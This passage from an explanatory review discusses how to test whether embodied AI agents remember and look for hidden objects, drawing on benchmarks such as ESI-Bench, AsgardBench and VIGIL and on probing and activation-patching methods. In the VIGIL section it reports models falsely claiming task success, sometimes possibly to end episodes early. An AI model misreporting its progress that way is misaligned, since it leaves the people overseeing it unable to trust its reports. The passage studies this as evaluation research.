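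The score also depends partly on how accurately the robot places the cube. A cube that lands on neither picture counts as a wrong answer, so a robot that chooses well but often misses both pictures can score about 50%. As with the cup task in Animal-AI, reporting choices separately from successes fixes this.

### Comparing agents trained with different amounts of information

A tester can also train several agents with different amounts of state information, rather than give hidden information to an agent that is already trained. Tao and colleagues call an environment memory-improvable if agents with more state information do better than agents with less, when other factors are roughly equal. Without this gap, a higher score for an agent with memory may well come from something other than memory, such as a larger network.

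A full comparison has four agents. One sees only the current observation, one has a memory it must learn to use, one gets a perfect record of its past observations, and one sees the full state. Suppose they score 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. Compared with seeing only the current observation, the perfect record adds 60 points and the learned memory adds 30. The full state adds another 15 points beyond the perfect record, which depend on information that was never in the agent's history, so no memory could supply them. A tester who compared the learned memory only with the full-state agent would wrongly attribute those 15 points to forgetting.

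For Battleship, Tao and colleagues set the upper limit at the average score of the best possible strategy for a player who remembers every shot, rather than the score of an agent that sees the ships. In Crafter, a survival game, the designers cropped the inventory out of the image, so the agent has to remember what it is carrying. The upper limit there was the score of an agent that could see the inventory but still could not see the whole world.

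The researchers tested three learning methods with memory, using 30 random seeds for each. In every environment they selected, these agents scored between the memoryless agent and the one with more information, partly because the researchers had chosen environments with a gap between those two. They left out one maze because it was also hard to explore and its rewards were rare, so a low score there would not have been clear evidence of poor memory.

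How an agent stores its history can matter as much as whether it has one. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared robot models trained on the same data, with the same underlying network and action system, that received the past in different forms. On the RoboMME tasks, a model that could review a continuous, time-stamped video succeeded 88.3% of the time. A model that received eight past frames without their order or times succeeded 31.5% of the time, and one that compressed the past into a small, constantly updated summary succeeded 20.6% of the time. A tester who had tried only the last model might have concluded that memory was of little use in these tasks.

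### When the oracle gives away the answer

An oracle can make a task so easy that success no longer requires the ability under study. In RoboMME, for example, subgoals with locations mean that an agent can find a covered cube by lifting whatever is at the given coordinates, even if it has no idea that anything is underneath. The 93.31% on the Permanence tasks is therefore good evidence about the robot's control of its arm, but not about whether it understands hidden objects.

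The tester can reduce this problem by supplying facts that the agent still has to use. The tester could give the location of every cube instead of just the target's, so that the agent has to pick out the right colour. If the agent instead got a record of the covering and the swaps, it would also have to work out the target's final position. If success falls sharply from one kind of help to the next, the agent probably can't do the extra step that the second kind requires.

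Supplying false information also helps. Yin and colleagues edited the video that their robot used as its memory and left the current image unchanged. In one task, the robot had seen a red block disappear under a cover. When the researchers spliced in frames from another episode, in which the red block went under a different cover, the robot chose the cover shown in those frames. Splicing in frames from another episode that showed the original cover did not change its choice, so the splicing itself did not cause the switch. In a counting task, hiding one completed action made the robot count one fewer and do an extra repetition.

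These edits show that the robot used the content of its history. But a robot that obeyed any coordinates the tester gave it would also follow false ones, so the test is informative about memory only if the false information is a record of events rather than an instruction.

### When the agent cannot use the oracle

If an oracle that supplies the hidden information doesn't help, the agent may have been unable to use the information in that form. For example, Kachaev and colleagues put their text questions to PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0 was built on, and it scored about 50% in every category. On colour it scored 47%, whereas π0 scored 86% by moving a cube. Since π0 could tell the colours apart, PaliGemma almost certainly could too, so the question format more likely caused the failure. PaliGemma's scores therefore can't show how much knowledge π0 lost when its developers trained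 it to control robots.

Coordinates cause a similar problem. Dai and colleagues gave subgoals from the same vision-language models to robots based on π0.5 and on OpenVLA. Adding locations to the subgoals raised π0.5's average success from 29.0% to 32.7% but lowered OpenVLA's from 21.6% to 19.5%. They suggest that π0.5 could make better use of coordinates because its original training included a lot of practice locating objects in images. The subgoals were predictions and contained errors, so format alone does not explain the difference.

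A tester can check whether the agent can use the format by supplying the same kind of information about a target in plain view. If the agent ignores a correct location even then, or does worse with it, a failure with hidden targets is not informative. The tester can also train the agent to use the format, as long as the training tasks don't also teach it how to find hidden objects.

Even an oracle that the agent can use may leave out something important. In one RoboMME task, the robot has to copy a winding path around several sticks. With true subgoals and locations, π0.5 succeeded 55.56% of the time. The version that kept 32 past frames and had no oracle succeeded 66.67% of the time, presumably because the frames showed the shape of the movement better than the subgoals did.

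For this reason, an oracle's score is not an upper limit. On RoboMME, Yin and colleagues' robot scored 88.3%, while the robot given true subgoals and locations scored 84.08%. On RoboMemArena, another memory benchmark, their robot scored 63.6% and the benchmark's own ground-truth oracle scored 46.1%.

Yin and colleagues see the 84.08% as a sign that systems which turn the past into a fixed summary lose information they later need, however accurate the summary is. The stick task supports this. But the robot with the oracle did worst of all on inserting a peg, which was difficult because it required precise movement. Their own robot also had a different underlying network and action system, so the gap of about 4 points between the two robots can't be attributed to memory alone.

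## When the agent could have moved to see

An oracle gives an agent information it lacked, but an embodied agent can often get such information itself by walking around a wall, lifting a cloth or tilting its camera. What is hidden from it therefore depends partly on what it does. A robot that misses a cup because it never looks behind a kettle may not know that a kettle can hide a cup.

An agent that could have moved to get a better view can fail in four ways:

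- It doesn't realise that information is missing, and answers from the view it has.
- It realises this but doesn't know where to look.
- It gets a better view and misreads it.
- It reads the better view correctly but keeps its first belief.

Suppose an agent has to say whether a chestnut is inside a glass. The chestnut is behind the glass but appears to be inside it from the starting point. One agent says "inside" at once. A second walks back and forth along the same line of sight. A third looks down from above and mistakes a reflection for the chestnut. A fourth looks from above, sees the chestnut on the table, and still says "inside".

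### Comparing poor, chosen and supplied views

All four agents get the same wrong answer. To separate them, a tester can ask the question with a fixed poor view, with views the agent chooses, and with informative views that the tester supplies. The predictions are:

| Fault | Fixed view | Chosen views | Supplied views | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't realise information is missing | low | low | high | Answers early, with high confidence |
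| Doesn't know where to look | low | low | high | Spends many steps on views that add nothing |
| Misreads the better view | low | low | low | The answer is visible in its images |
| Keeps its first belief | low | low | high, unless it has already committed to an answer | Same answer before and after a contrary view |

The tester can identify only misreading from the scores alone. To identify the other faults, the tester also needs a record of what the agent did. The tester can also tell the agent that its view is incomplete. If the agent then looks in the right place, it knew where to look but hadn't realised that it needed to.

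To check whether an agent failed to revise a mistaken belief, the tester can show the images the agent collected to a fresh copy of the same model, without the agent's reasoning. If the copy answers correctly, the images contained the answer, and the agent probably kept its initial belief despite them. If the copy also fails, a person can check whether the images were uninformative or the model misread them.

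### ESI-Bench

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ESI-BENCH*, ran this comparison on 3,081 task instances in 29 subcategories, all set in simulated rooms. The agent starts from a view chosen to be insufficient for answering. It then has up to 30 steps to move, turn, pick things up or pour water before giving an answer and its confidence in that answer. The researchers discarded tasks whose relevant objects appeared in none of the rendered views, which is a form of input check.

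They added a fourth condition, 30 views along a random path, to test whether more images help by themselves. The supplied views came from a sequence of actions that human reviewers had checked. Twenty-eight people did the tasks through the same interface, with the same images, actions and step limit. The scores, in percent, include averages that count every subcategory equally:

| | Fixed view | Random views | Chosen views | Supplied views |
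|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subcategories, GPT-5 | 37.7 | 38.4 | 50.5 | 70.0 |
| All subcategories, Gemini 3.1 | 39.9 | 39.1 | 52.3 | 71.3 |
| All subcategories, people | 47.7 | 48.7 | 75.3 | 82.7 |
| Partial occlusion, GPT-5 | 32.6 | 26.3 | 47.4 | 86.3 |
| Partial occlusion, Gemini 3.1 | 30.5 | 32.6 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Partial occlusion, people | 37.9 | 34.7 | 80.0 | 87.4 |
| Triangle shapes, GPT-5 | 25.3 | 20.4 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
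| Triangle shapes, Gemini 3.1 | 27.5 | 22.3 | 27.5 | 44.6 |
| Triangle shapes, people | 32.4 | 33.5 | 74.3 | 86.3 |

(The people's average for the fixed view leaves out one subcategory that has no score.)

When GPT-5 had to find its own views, it got (50.5 − 37.7) / (70.0 − 37.7), or about 40%, of the gain it got from the supplied views. Gemini also got about 40%, and people got 79%. People were only moderately better than the models at reading the supplied views, but much better at finding good views for themselves.

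### One item step by step

In one partial-occlusion task, for example, the agent is asked whether the object behind a wall is a golf stick or an umbrella. To build such a task, the software picks a target that people easily mistake for something else when it is partly covered. It then picks a plausible occluder and scales it to 1.1 times the target's size in each dimension. The agent starts 15 degrees to the side of the line through the two objects, level with the middle of the target.

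If the objects are upright cylinders seen from a distance, with their centres 1.2 target-widths apart, an occluder viewed from straight ahead might cover the whole target with 0.05 widths to spare on each side. From 15 degrees, the occluder appears to shift sideways by 1.2 × sin 15° = 0.31 widths, so about a quarter of the target shows (0.31 − 0.05 = 0.26). The agent has to move round to about 61 degrees, where the shift reaches 1.05 widths, to see the whole target. A small step sideways exposes a little more of the target, but perhaps not the part that distinguishes an umbrella from a golf stick.

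When they were given the views, GPT-5, Gemini and people all identified the target in 86% to 88% of tasks. When they had to find the views themselves, GPT-5 scored 47.4%, Gemini 70.5% and people 80.0%. GPT-5 evidently recognises these objects about as well as Gemini, so its lower score very probably comes from how it looked for views or when it stopped looking.

The triangle tasks, which ask what shape three objects form, give the opposite result. GPT-5 scored 26.0% even with the supplied views, so choosing better views would not have been enough.

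### How much of the failure is a failure to look?

Hong and colleagues conclude that most failures come from poor choices of action rather than weak perception, but the averages only partly support this. Supplying good views removes about 40% of either model's failures, and it removes more than half of GPT-5's failures in only 8 of the 29 subcategories. Some of the remaining questions may, however, be too hard for anyone. If the highest achievable score is the 82.7% that people scored with supplied views, good views remove just over 60% of the avoidable failures.

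One of the researchers' main examples is also weaker than it appears. In the rigid-containment tasks, the agent has to work out which object fits in which container. GPT-5 scored 42.5% when it chose its own views and 95.0% when it was given views. But the recorded images include frames from before and after each object goes into its container, so the supplied views may have shown GPT-5 the solution. If so, the higher score is little evidence that GPT-5 had only been looking in the wrong places.

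The random views hardly helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that the views may have missed the important places or overloaded the models with images. People do well when they choose where to look but gained only one point from the random views, which makes the first explanation more likely.

The researchers also found that models answer early, with high confidence, and rarely look for evidence against their first guess. In one task, a model had to say whether an object was a cupboard or a piano. It guessed cupboard, moved backwards and to the left, saw nothing that changed its guess, and gave the same wrong answer with more confidence than before.

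The researchers present this as a failure to revise a belief, but the model never saw a view that contradicted it. The same problem affects their figures for whole episodes:

| | Saw a view that could tell the answers apart | Changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62.7% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 31.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5 | 28.7% | 16.4% |

People changed their answers more than twice as often as the models, but they also got an informative view about twice as often. Dividing the rate of answer changes (second column) by the rate of informative views (first column) gives 66% for people, 60% for Gemini and 57% for GPT-5. This comparison is rough, because an answer can change without an informative view, but it suggests that the models' main problem was failing to find contrary evidence rather than ignoring it.

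A cleaner test of revision makes sure that the agent's first belief becomes false. *Theory of Space* (2026) does this with a false-belief test and reports "belief inertia", in which agents fail to overwrite outdated beliefs. Belief inertia is better evidence of the fourth fault than a low rate of changed answers, provided the tester checks that the agent saw the change. The paper also found that GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the model had to gather information itself, and that models explored repetitively.

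### Removing the search

Another way to study the last two faults is to remove the need to search. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) does this with 108 household tasks. When the agent issues a command such as "find mug", the simulator puts the agent in front of the mug. Other commands pick up, clean or put away objects without fine control of a hand. The designers kept the task's objects out of closed containers, removed duplicates, and took out the pepper shaker because it looked almost identical to the salt shaker.

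The remaining test is whether the agent uses what it sees. At each turn it writes a plan for the rest of the task, but the simulator carries out only the first action. The agent then gets new images and a signal that the action succeeded or failed. For example, an agent told to drink coffee from a mug may have to change its plan when it finds that the mug is dirty, and again when it finds that the sink is too full to wash it in.

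The researchers also ran the models without images. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Images | Text only | Text only, with reasons for failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 | 36.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 35.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3 | 25.0 | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4 | 13.9 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.4 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 16.9 |

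The strongest models clearly used the images, but a third of the tasks did not require them. A model without images could wash every dish in case it was dirty, though the extra steps might exceed the step limit. Explanations of failure, such as "Mug must be in the SinkBasin to clean", can also make up for missing images. Qwen did better with these explanations and no images than with images and a plain success signal.

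Most of the models needed the success signal too. Without it, Kimi's score with images fell from 68.8% to 55.2%, so it could not always see whether its last action had worked. Tupini and colleagues also report that performance falls without the image from before the last action. Kimi and GPT-4o did score lower without that image, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher (77.8% and 78.7%). With 108 tasks, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

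In a summary of Microsoft's *AsgardBench*, the developers attribute the failures to missed visual details, lost track of progress, and plans that did not change in time. The success rates don't separate these causes. GPT-4o, for example, mistook a reflection for flames and concluded that a pan was on fire. A tester could ask the model whether a mug is dirty before it plans. If it says "dirty" and still pours the coffee, it has failed to revise its plan.

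### Completing a task without knowing it

An agent can also reach its target without noticing. Most tests would count that as a success if the episode ended there, and as a failure if the agent wandered off. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scores reaching the target and noticing it separately, in a test called VIGIL. The agent sees only first-person images, gets no signal that an action worked, and has to end the episode with a report such as "success", "fail", "open" or "off".

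For an episode τ that ends in state s, the two scores are:

- W(τ) = 1 if s meets the task's condition, otherwise 0.
- B(τ) = 1 if W(τ) = 1 and the agent's last action is a report that matches s, otherwise 0.

The difference W − B is the share of episodes in which the agent met the condition but did not correctly report it. The researchers ran 20 models on 1,000 episodes of eight kinds, two of which are directly relevant to looking. In view search, the target starts out of sight, and W is 1 if it comes into view at any point. In state verification, the agent sees an object and has to report its state, such as whether it is open or closed.

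| Model | All tasks, W / B | View search, W / B | State verification, W / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 / 56.4 | 71.2 / 71.2 | 95.2 / 90.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 / 37.1 | 29.6 / 29.6 | 94.4 / 80.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 / 17.4 | 50.4 / 36.8 | 86.4 / 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 / 24.7 | 64.8 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 72.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 / 21.1 | 65.6 / 64.8 | 73.6 / 45.6 |

Doubao and InternVL completed about the same share of tasks, but Doubao reported far more of its successes. InternVL ran out of steps without reporting success in 201 of the 399 episodes where it met the condition. In view search, an agent can bring the target into view just by spinning around, so W alone would overstate what the agent noticed.

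State verification requires no search, so it tests more directly whether a model can read a view. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing should be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) reported correctly in 62% (45.6 / 73.6) of the episodes that met the viewing condition. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored 94.4% for W but 0.0% for B because it never used the words "on", "off", "open" or "closed". Its score for B reflects a failure to follow the reporting format and doesn't show that it couldn't see whether a cupboard was open.

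Premature reports may indicate that an agent doesn't realise what it is missing. GPT-5.4 gave a false report in 54.0% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9%. Across ten models, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came before the agent had made any progress. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have misjudged the situation or used the report to end the episode early. Rewarding a correct report more than an early exit would help to distinguish these explanations, if the model responds to such incentives.

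They also tested whether the reporting problems came from trouble with movement, by telling the agents when their path was blocked or an object was out of reach. With this feedback, Gemini's W rose by 13.9 points and its B by 13.0, so it recognised nearly all of its extra successes. Claude Sonnet 4 became less hasty, with its false reports falling by 23.0 points and its step count rising, but its B rose by only 0.9.

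### Whether the target has to be in view

In object search, the usual task is to find something like a chair in an unfamiliar building and stop beside it. The scoring rule determines whether the agent must have seen the chair. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) set out a now common standard in *ObjectNav Revisited*. The agent must choose to stop at a place it can physically occupy, within about 1 metre of the object's surface. They offer two options for visibility: either at least one pixel of the object is in the image when the agent stops, or the agent could see the object from there by turning or tilting its camera, which they call oracle visibility.

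Other researchers use looser or stricter rules. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) requires only that the robot stop within 1 metre. *VLPG-Nav* (2024) requires the robot to centre the object in its view. If an agent stops 0.8 metres from a chair, the rules give these verdicts:

| When the agent stops | Distance only | Oracle visibility | At least one pixel | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
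| Chair in the middle of the image | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Edge of the chair in the image | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Chair directly behind the agent | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Chair on the other side of a wall | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Batra and colleagues designed the rules to measure navigation, not how well an agent detects or frames an object. Oracle visibility suits that purpose, and the 2020 Habitat navigation challenge used it. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022) later used it for a task where the agent must find the particular object shown in a photograph. But a pass under this rule doesn't show that the agent ever saw the chair. It may have stopped in the middle of a dining room because dining rooms usually contain chairs.

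A strict rule can make the opposite mistake and fail an agent that has seen the object. In *FlySearch* (2025), a drone has to finish less than 10 metres above an object, with the object's centre inside the camera's field of view. The researchers acknowledge that an agent could see a large part of the object and still fail because the centre is out of view, so they instruct the agent to centre itself on the object.

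How the search ends matters as much as whether the target was visible. *Learning Active Camera for Multi-Object Navigation* (2022) ends the search for each object automatically when the agent reaches it. This is reasonable for comparing how efficiently agents explore, but an agent could succeed without recognising anything. To test whether the agent knows the target, a tester should require it to decide when to stop, check the saved images for the target, and ask the agent what it has found.

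### When to count a failure to look

It is fair to fault an agent for not looking if it had time to move and see what was hidden, knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, and had some reason to suspect its view was incomplete.

Step limits are the easiest of these to check, by raising the limit and seeing whether the score improves. In ESI-Bench, Gemini's score rose quickly up to about 15 steps and hardly changed after 30, so the limit does not explain its failures. VIGIL allows 20 steps for view search, and its camera covers 90 degrees, so three turns are enough to look all the way round. In AsgardBench, the limit is 1.5 to 2 times the length of a solution found by a program that knows the scene perfectly and never has to check anything (with a minimum of 15 to 20 steps). When the stronger models failed, they had mostly reached this limit, and some might have succeeded with more steps.

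Instructions and rewards can also make it sensible not to look. Suppose the reward for a correct answer is R, looking raises the chance of a correct answer from p to q, and the steps needed to look carry a total penalty of c. Looking is worthwhile only if (q − p) × R > c. If R is 1 and ten steps of looking raise the chance from 50% to 90%, looking is worthwhile at a penalty of 0.02 per step but not at 0.05. An agent trained with the higher penalty that answers immediately has learned its task well, and we can't tell from this behavior whether it knows where to look.

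Some common scores contain such a penalty. Batra and colleagues recommend one that multiplies success by the ratio of the shortest route's length to the agent's, capped at 1. An agent that walks 8 metres to a chair 5 metres away, because it checked behind a wall first, scores 0.625 instead of 1. Turning on the spot doesn't lengthen the route, so looking around lowers the score only if the agent walks further to do it.

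ESI-Bench has no such penalty, and its prompt includes the instruction "Do not answer until you have enough evidence." A model that answers after two steps from an ambiguous view has ignored that instruction, and the tester can reasonably count that against it. This is harder to justify if the first view gives no hint of a problem. When a chestnut behind a glass looks exactly like one inside it, the agent has to know in general that glass can mislead. This knowledge is worth testing, but the tester should report it separately from the agent's ability to find and interpret a better view once it knows it needs one.

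## Looking for hidden objects in the agent's internal state

An agent that goes to the wrong place may still have kept track of the object. In the paired tasks, for example, it could remember the right hole but get stuck on the ramp. Better tasks remove some such obstacles, but a tester can rarely be sure of removing them all. The tester can instead look for the object's location in the agent's activations, the numbers its neural network computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action.

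Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier they train to predict some fact from the agent's activations. Training the probe does not change the agent.

### Training a probe

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes the standard procedure for robot models, which is to run the model, save the activations at each layer, and fit a linear function from the activations to the fact of interest. For a reward hidden in one of 12 holes, the steps would be:

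1. Let the agent watch the reward fall into a randomly chosen hole, then cover all the holes and turn the agent round.
2. Before the agent moves, save its activations z and the number of the correct hole.
3. Repeat this in thousands of episodes with varied layouts.
4. Train the probe, which gives each hole k a score wₖ · z + bₖ and predicts the hole with the highest score.
5. Test the probe on new episodes in new scenes, where guessing would be right 1 time in 12.

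Step 2 comes before the agent moves because the activations of an agent already walking towards hole 3 reflect its heading. A probe could predict the hole from those activations even if the agent were following a habit.

### What to compare the score with

If the probe is right 60% of the time, that is far above chance, but the agent may not have learned to track anything. The tester needs several comparisons:

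| Comparison | What an equally high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same network with random, untrained weights | The network keeps a trace of what it sees without having learned to |
| Labels shuffled between episodes | The same episodes are in the training and test data, and the probe recognises them |
| A probe given only the current image | Something still in view gives the location away |
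| Episodes where the agent never saw the reward | The layout or another clue gives the location away |

An untrained network with memory can score well above chance, so the difference between the trained and untrained networks is more informative than the trained network's score.

The hidden location also has to vary independently of the layout. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a robot had to put a named fruit on a plate. When the researchers moved the fruit, the robot grasped it in only 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise reached for its old location. If a target never moves, a probe can score 100% by always predicting the same location, whatever the activations contain.

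Even a comparison with a never-shown object can be too weak. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026), Xie and Alanwar tested Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a model that predicts the next part of a video. A box closed over a ball, moved, and opened again. Cosmos favoured a visible ball by 20.1 nats more than when the box had never held one (each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). The advantage disappeared (−2.7 nats) when the comparison scenes instead showed a ball leaving the picture just as the box closed. Cosmos apparently predicted a ball somewhere in the scene, but not specifically in the box.

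A large probe can also compute something that the tester then credits to the agent. Suppose an agent's memory holds only a block's last known position, its speed, and the time since it disappeared. A large probe could calculate where the block is now, even if the agent never does. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) compared two probes on FloWM, a model that predicts video of a room with sliding blocks. FloWM received 70 frames and had to predict the next 70.

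A small probe that read one cell of FloWM's memory at a time found 96% of the blocks that would have been in the camera's view, and a large probe that read the whole memory found 97%. Of the blocks out of view, the small probe found 66% and the large one 89%. The large probe had about 7 million parameters for each block colour, more than half as many as FloWM. The large probe may have calculated the extra positions itself, or it may have found positions that FloWM had spread over several cells. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison can't separate these explanations, because the probes differed both in size and in how much of the memory they read at once.

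### Hidden objects in a game of hide-and-seek

*Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of whether agents learn to represent hidden objects through play. The agents played Cache, a form of hide-and-seek in which one agent hides an object in a simulated home and another looks for it. The researchers distinguished the network's representation of a single image from its memory, which combines images over time. They trained linear probes on the memory and tested them on new scenes and objects.

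In one test, the hider moved an object until it was either inside or behind another object, and the probe predicted which. It was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the best of the other models. In another, an object travelled along a path until it was completely out of sight. The probe predicted its location correctly 64% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the next best model.

Playing Cache therefore seems to have improved the agents' memory for hidden objects, but most of the 64% did not depend on it. The first test is also harder to interpret because the hider had moved the object itself, so its memory may have held a record of its own movements as well as what it had seen.

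The researchers also looked for an effect on behaviour. They turned the seeker away from an object it had seen, removed the object, and had the seeker take four more steps. A probe could still detect whether the seeker had seen the object. The seeker was also more likely than a control agent to turn back towards it, but only by 0.08 in log-odds. If the control agent turned back 50% of the time, the seeker would turn back about 52% of the time.

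### A language model's map of a visible maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used probes to explain an agent's mistakes. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in mazes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It received each maze as text, with one symbol per square, and chose one move at a time.

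The text showed the model the whole maze. The researchers had first tried covering unexplored squares with fog, but they dropped that version because the model kept retracing its steps, walking into walls and heading for known dead ends. Their results therefore show how well the model takes in what it is shown, but provide little evidence about its memory for hidden things.

The probe received the coordinates of one square and activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. It predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, and repeating this for every square produced a map. A two-layer probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% in 11 by 11 mazes. On average it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it recovered the walls poorly. After the model had reasoned about its move,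 the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that the activations had by then shifted towards choosing the next move.

A linear probe was right about only 39.1% of squares in the 11 by 11 mazes, and the researchers infer that the model stores the map in a non-linear form. This does not follow from the way they set up the probe. For a square at (x, y), a linear probe's preference for "goal" over "open space" is

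w · z + ux + vy + b.

Only the term ux + vy changes from one square to another, and it doesn't depend on the activations z. The probe therefore can't locate a goal that moves between mazes, however simply the model stores the goal's position. A fairer test would be to train linear probes to predict the goal's row and column. When the researchers used probes to predict the distance to the goal, the linear probe did almost as well as the larger one before reasoning, with an average error of 3.4 steps compared with 3.2.

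The study reports no control with an untrained network or shuffled labels. A probe given only the coordinates would also be a useful control, because in an 11 by 11 maze with a wall around the edge, a probe that knows the maze's size can label the 40 edge squares, out of 121, without any other information from the activations.

### Did wrong maps cause the wrong moves?

The researchers next asked whether the model's mistakes made sense on its decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true maze were optimal on the decoded map, with a range of 37.4% to 88.4% depending on maze size and wall density. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

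Some of these matches are bound to be coincidences. The model has only four possible moves, and often two of them are equally good, so a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right. The errors in the decoded map may also come from the probe rather than the model. More of the model's moves were optimal in the true maze (86.9%) than on the decoded map (82.5%), but the reverse should be true if the map showed what the model believed.

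The published rates also make it possible to estimate how often a move was right on one map and wrong on the other:

| Maze size | Right only in the true maze | Right only on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 8.6% of moves | 1.3% of moves |
| 15 by 15 | 13.1% of moves | 12.8% of moves |

In the small mazes, probe errors probably caused most of these disagreements. In the largest mazes, the two maps explained the moves equally well, which is better evidence that the model itself had represented the maze incorrectly. To see how many mistakes a wrong map explains by chance, the researchers could shift the agent and goal in random directions, by as much as the probe typically misplaces them, and repeat the calculation.

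Arghal and colleagues attribute the poorer fit to using only the single most likely square for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the true maze did. But allowing more candidates should also make more moves count as right, so this result only weakly supports their explanation.

### Information that is present but has little effect

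A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the rest of the network may not use it. Xie and Alanwar found an example of this in V-JEPA 2, a video model. Its encoder turns the visible parts of a video into activations, and its predictor uses them to work out what the hidden parts contain. The model they tested doesn't choose actions, though researchers also use such models for planning.

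After a box had closed over a ball and moved on, a probe on the encoder's activations detected whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy throughout the 3.5 seconds tested. In matched scenes where the box opened again, the researchers applied the same probe to the predictor's output for the reopened box. The probe detected the ball in 2% of scenes after about half a second and in none after longer delays.

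However, a new probe trained on the predictor's own output distinguished these scenes from the controls 99% to 100% of the time. The predictor's output therefore carried a trace of the ball, but in a different form from the one the encoder uses for a ball that is present. A tester using a single probe might have concluded that the predictor remembered the ball (with the new probe) or that it had lost all trace of the ball (with the encoder's probe). The encoder's high score is not evidence of lasting memory either, because the encoder processes all the frames of a clip together.

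Robot models can also encode information that they don't act on. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed a robot's instruction to name a different object in the same scene. In simulation, four models still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Yet linear probes accurately identified the newly named object from the models' activations. The researchers had paired every scene with six instructions, so the probes could not infer the object from the scene alone.

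The new instruction also changed the models' intermediate predictions of their actions, but it rarely changed which object the robot chose. All the objects were visible, and it is not surprising that a network's activations contain a name it has just received. Finding a hidden object's location in the activations would be more impressive, because the current input doesn't include it, but that information could have just as little influence on the agent's choice.

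### Changing the activations

A researcher can test whether an agent uses a piece of information by changing it inside the network and watching what the agent does. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one episode into another. With the 12 holes, the researcher could save the activations from an episode where the reward fell into hole 3 and copy them into an otherwise identical episode where it fell into hole 9. If the agent now goes to hole 3, the copied activations affect its choice.

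The copied activations may include more than the reward's location, such as a plan to turn left. With a linear probe, the tester can make a narrower change:

z′ = z + α(w₃ − w₉).

This raises the probe's score for hole 3 relative to hole 9 by α‖w₃ − w₉‖², where α sets the size of the change. As a control, the tester should add a random change of the same size. If the random change also sends the agent to hole 3, the original change may simply have disrupted the network.

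Arghal and colleagues tried activation patching on GPT-OSS-20B, using pairs of 7 by 7 mazes in which moving the agent or the goal changed the correct move. Copying the activations of a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once changed it, but only at the text of the maze or immediately before the answer. In a control where both mazes called for the same move, patching left the move unchanged in all 144 attempts.

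The single-layer result doesn't show that the model ignores its map. Other layers may hold the same information and make up for the changed one, just as a robot can manage without an input that duplicates another. The all-layer result is also weak evidence about the map. Replacing every layer's activations for the text of the maze is almost the same as giving the model a different maze, so a change in the move is unsurprising. The researchers accept that they have not established a causal link between the decoded map and the model's behaviour.

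### What attribution maps can and cannot show

Researchers also use attribution maps, or saliency maps, to look for the information an agent uses. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One example is the map of the CoinRun critic, which highlighted the end wall and sometimes the coin. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 46 claims about game-playing agents that other researchers had based on such maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

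Atrey and colleagues tested similar claims by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, the map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When they moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighting did not consistently follow it, even if they moved the ball and paddle too. In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the score display. Changing the displayed score in four ways reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, so the score did affect how the agent played, but the highlighting stayed much the same and did not indicate the size of the effect.

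They conclude that attribution maps are useful for suggesting explanations, which researchers should then test with counterfactual experiments like these. Such tests are especially important for hidden objects, because a map of the current image can't highlight something that isn't in it. It might highlight the wall in front of a reward, but the agent could be responding to the wall only as an obstacle.

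In a counterfactual experiment, the agent would watch the reward go behind one of two walls, and the final image would be the same in both cases. The tester would then check whether the agent's choice depends on which wall it was. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes to the game would not work well with agents that have a memory, so the tester should start a new episode for each version. That way, the agent's memory doesn't contain the reward's location from the previous version.
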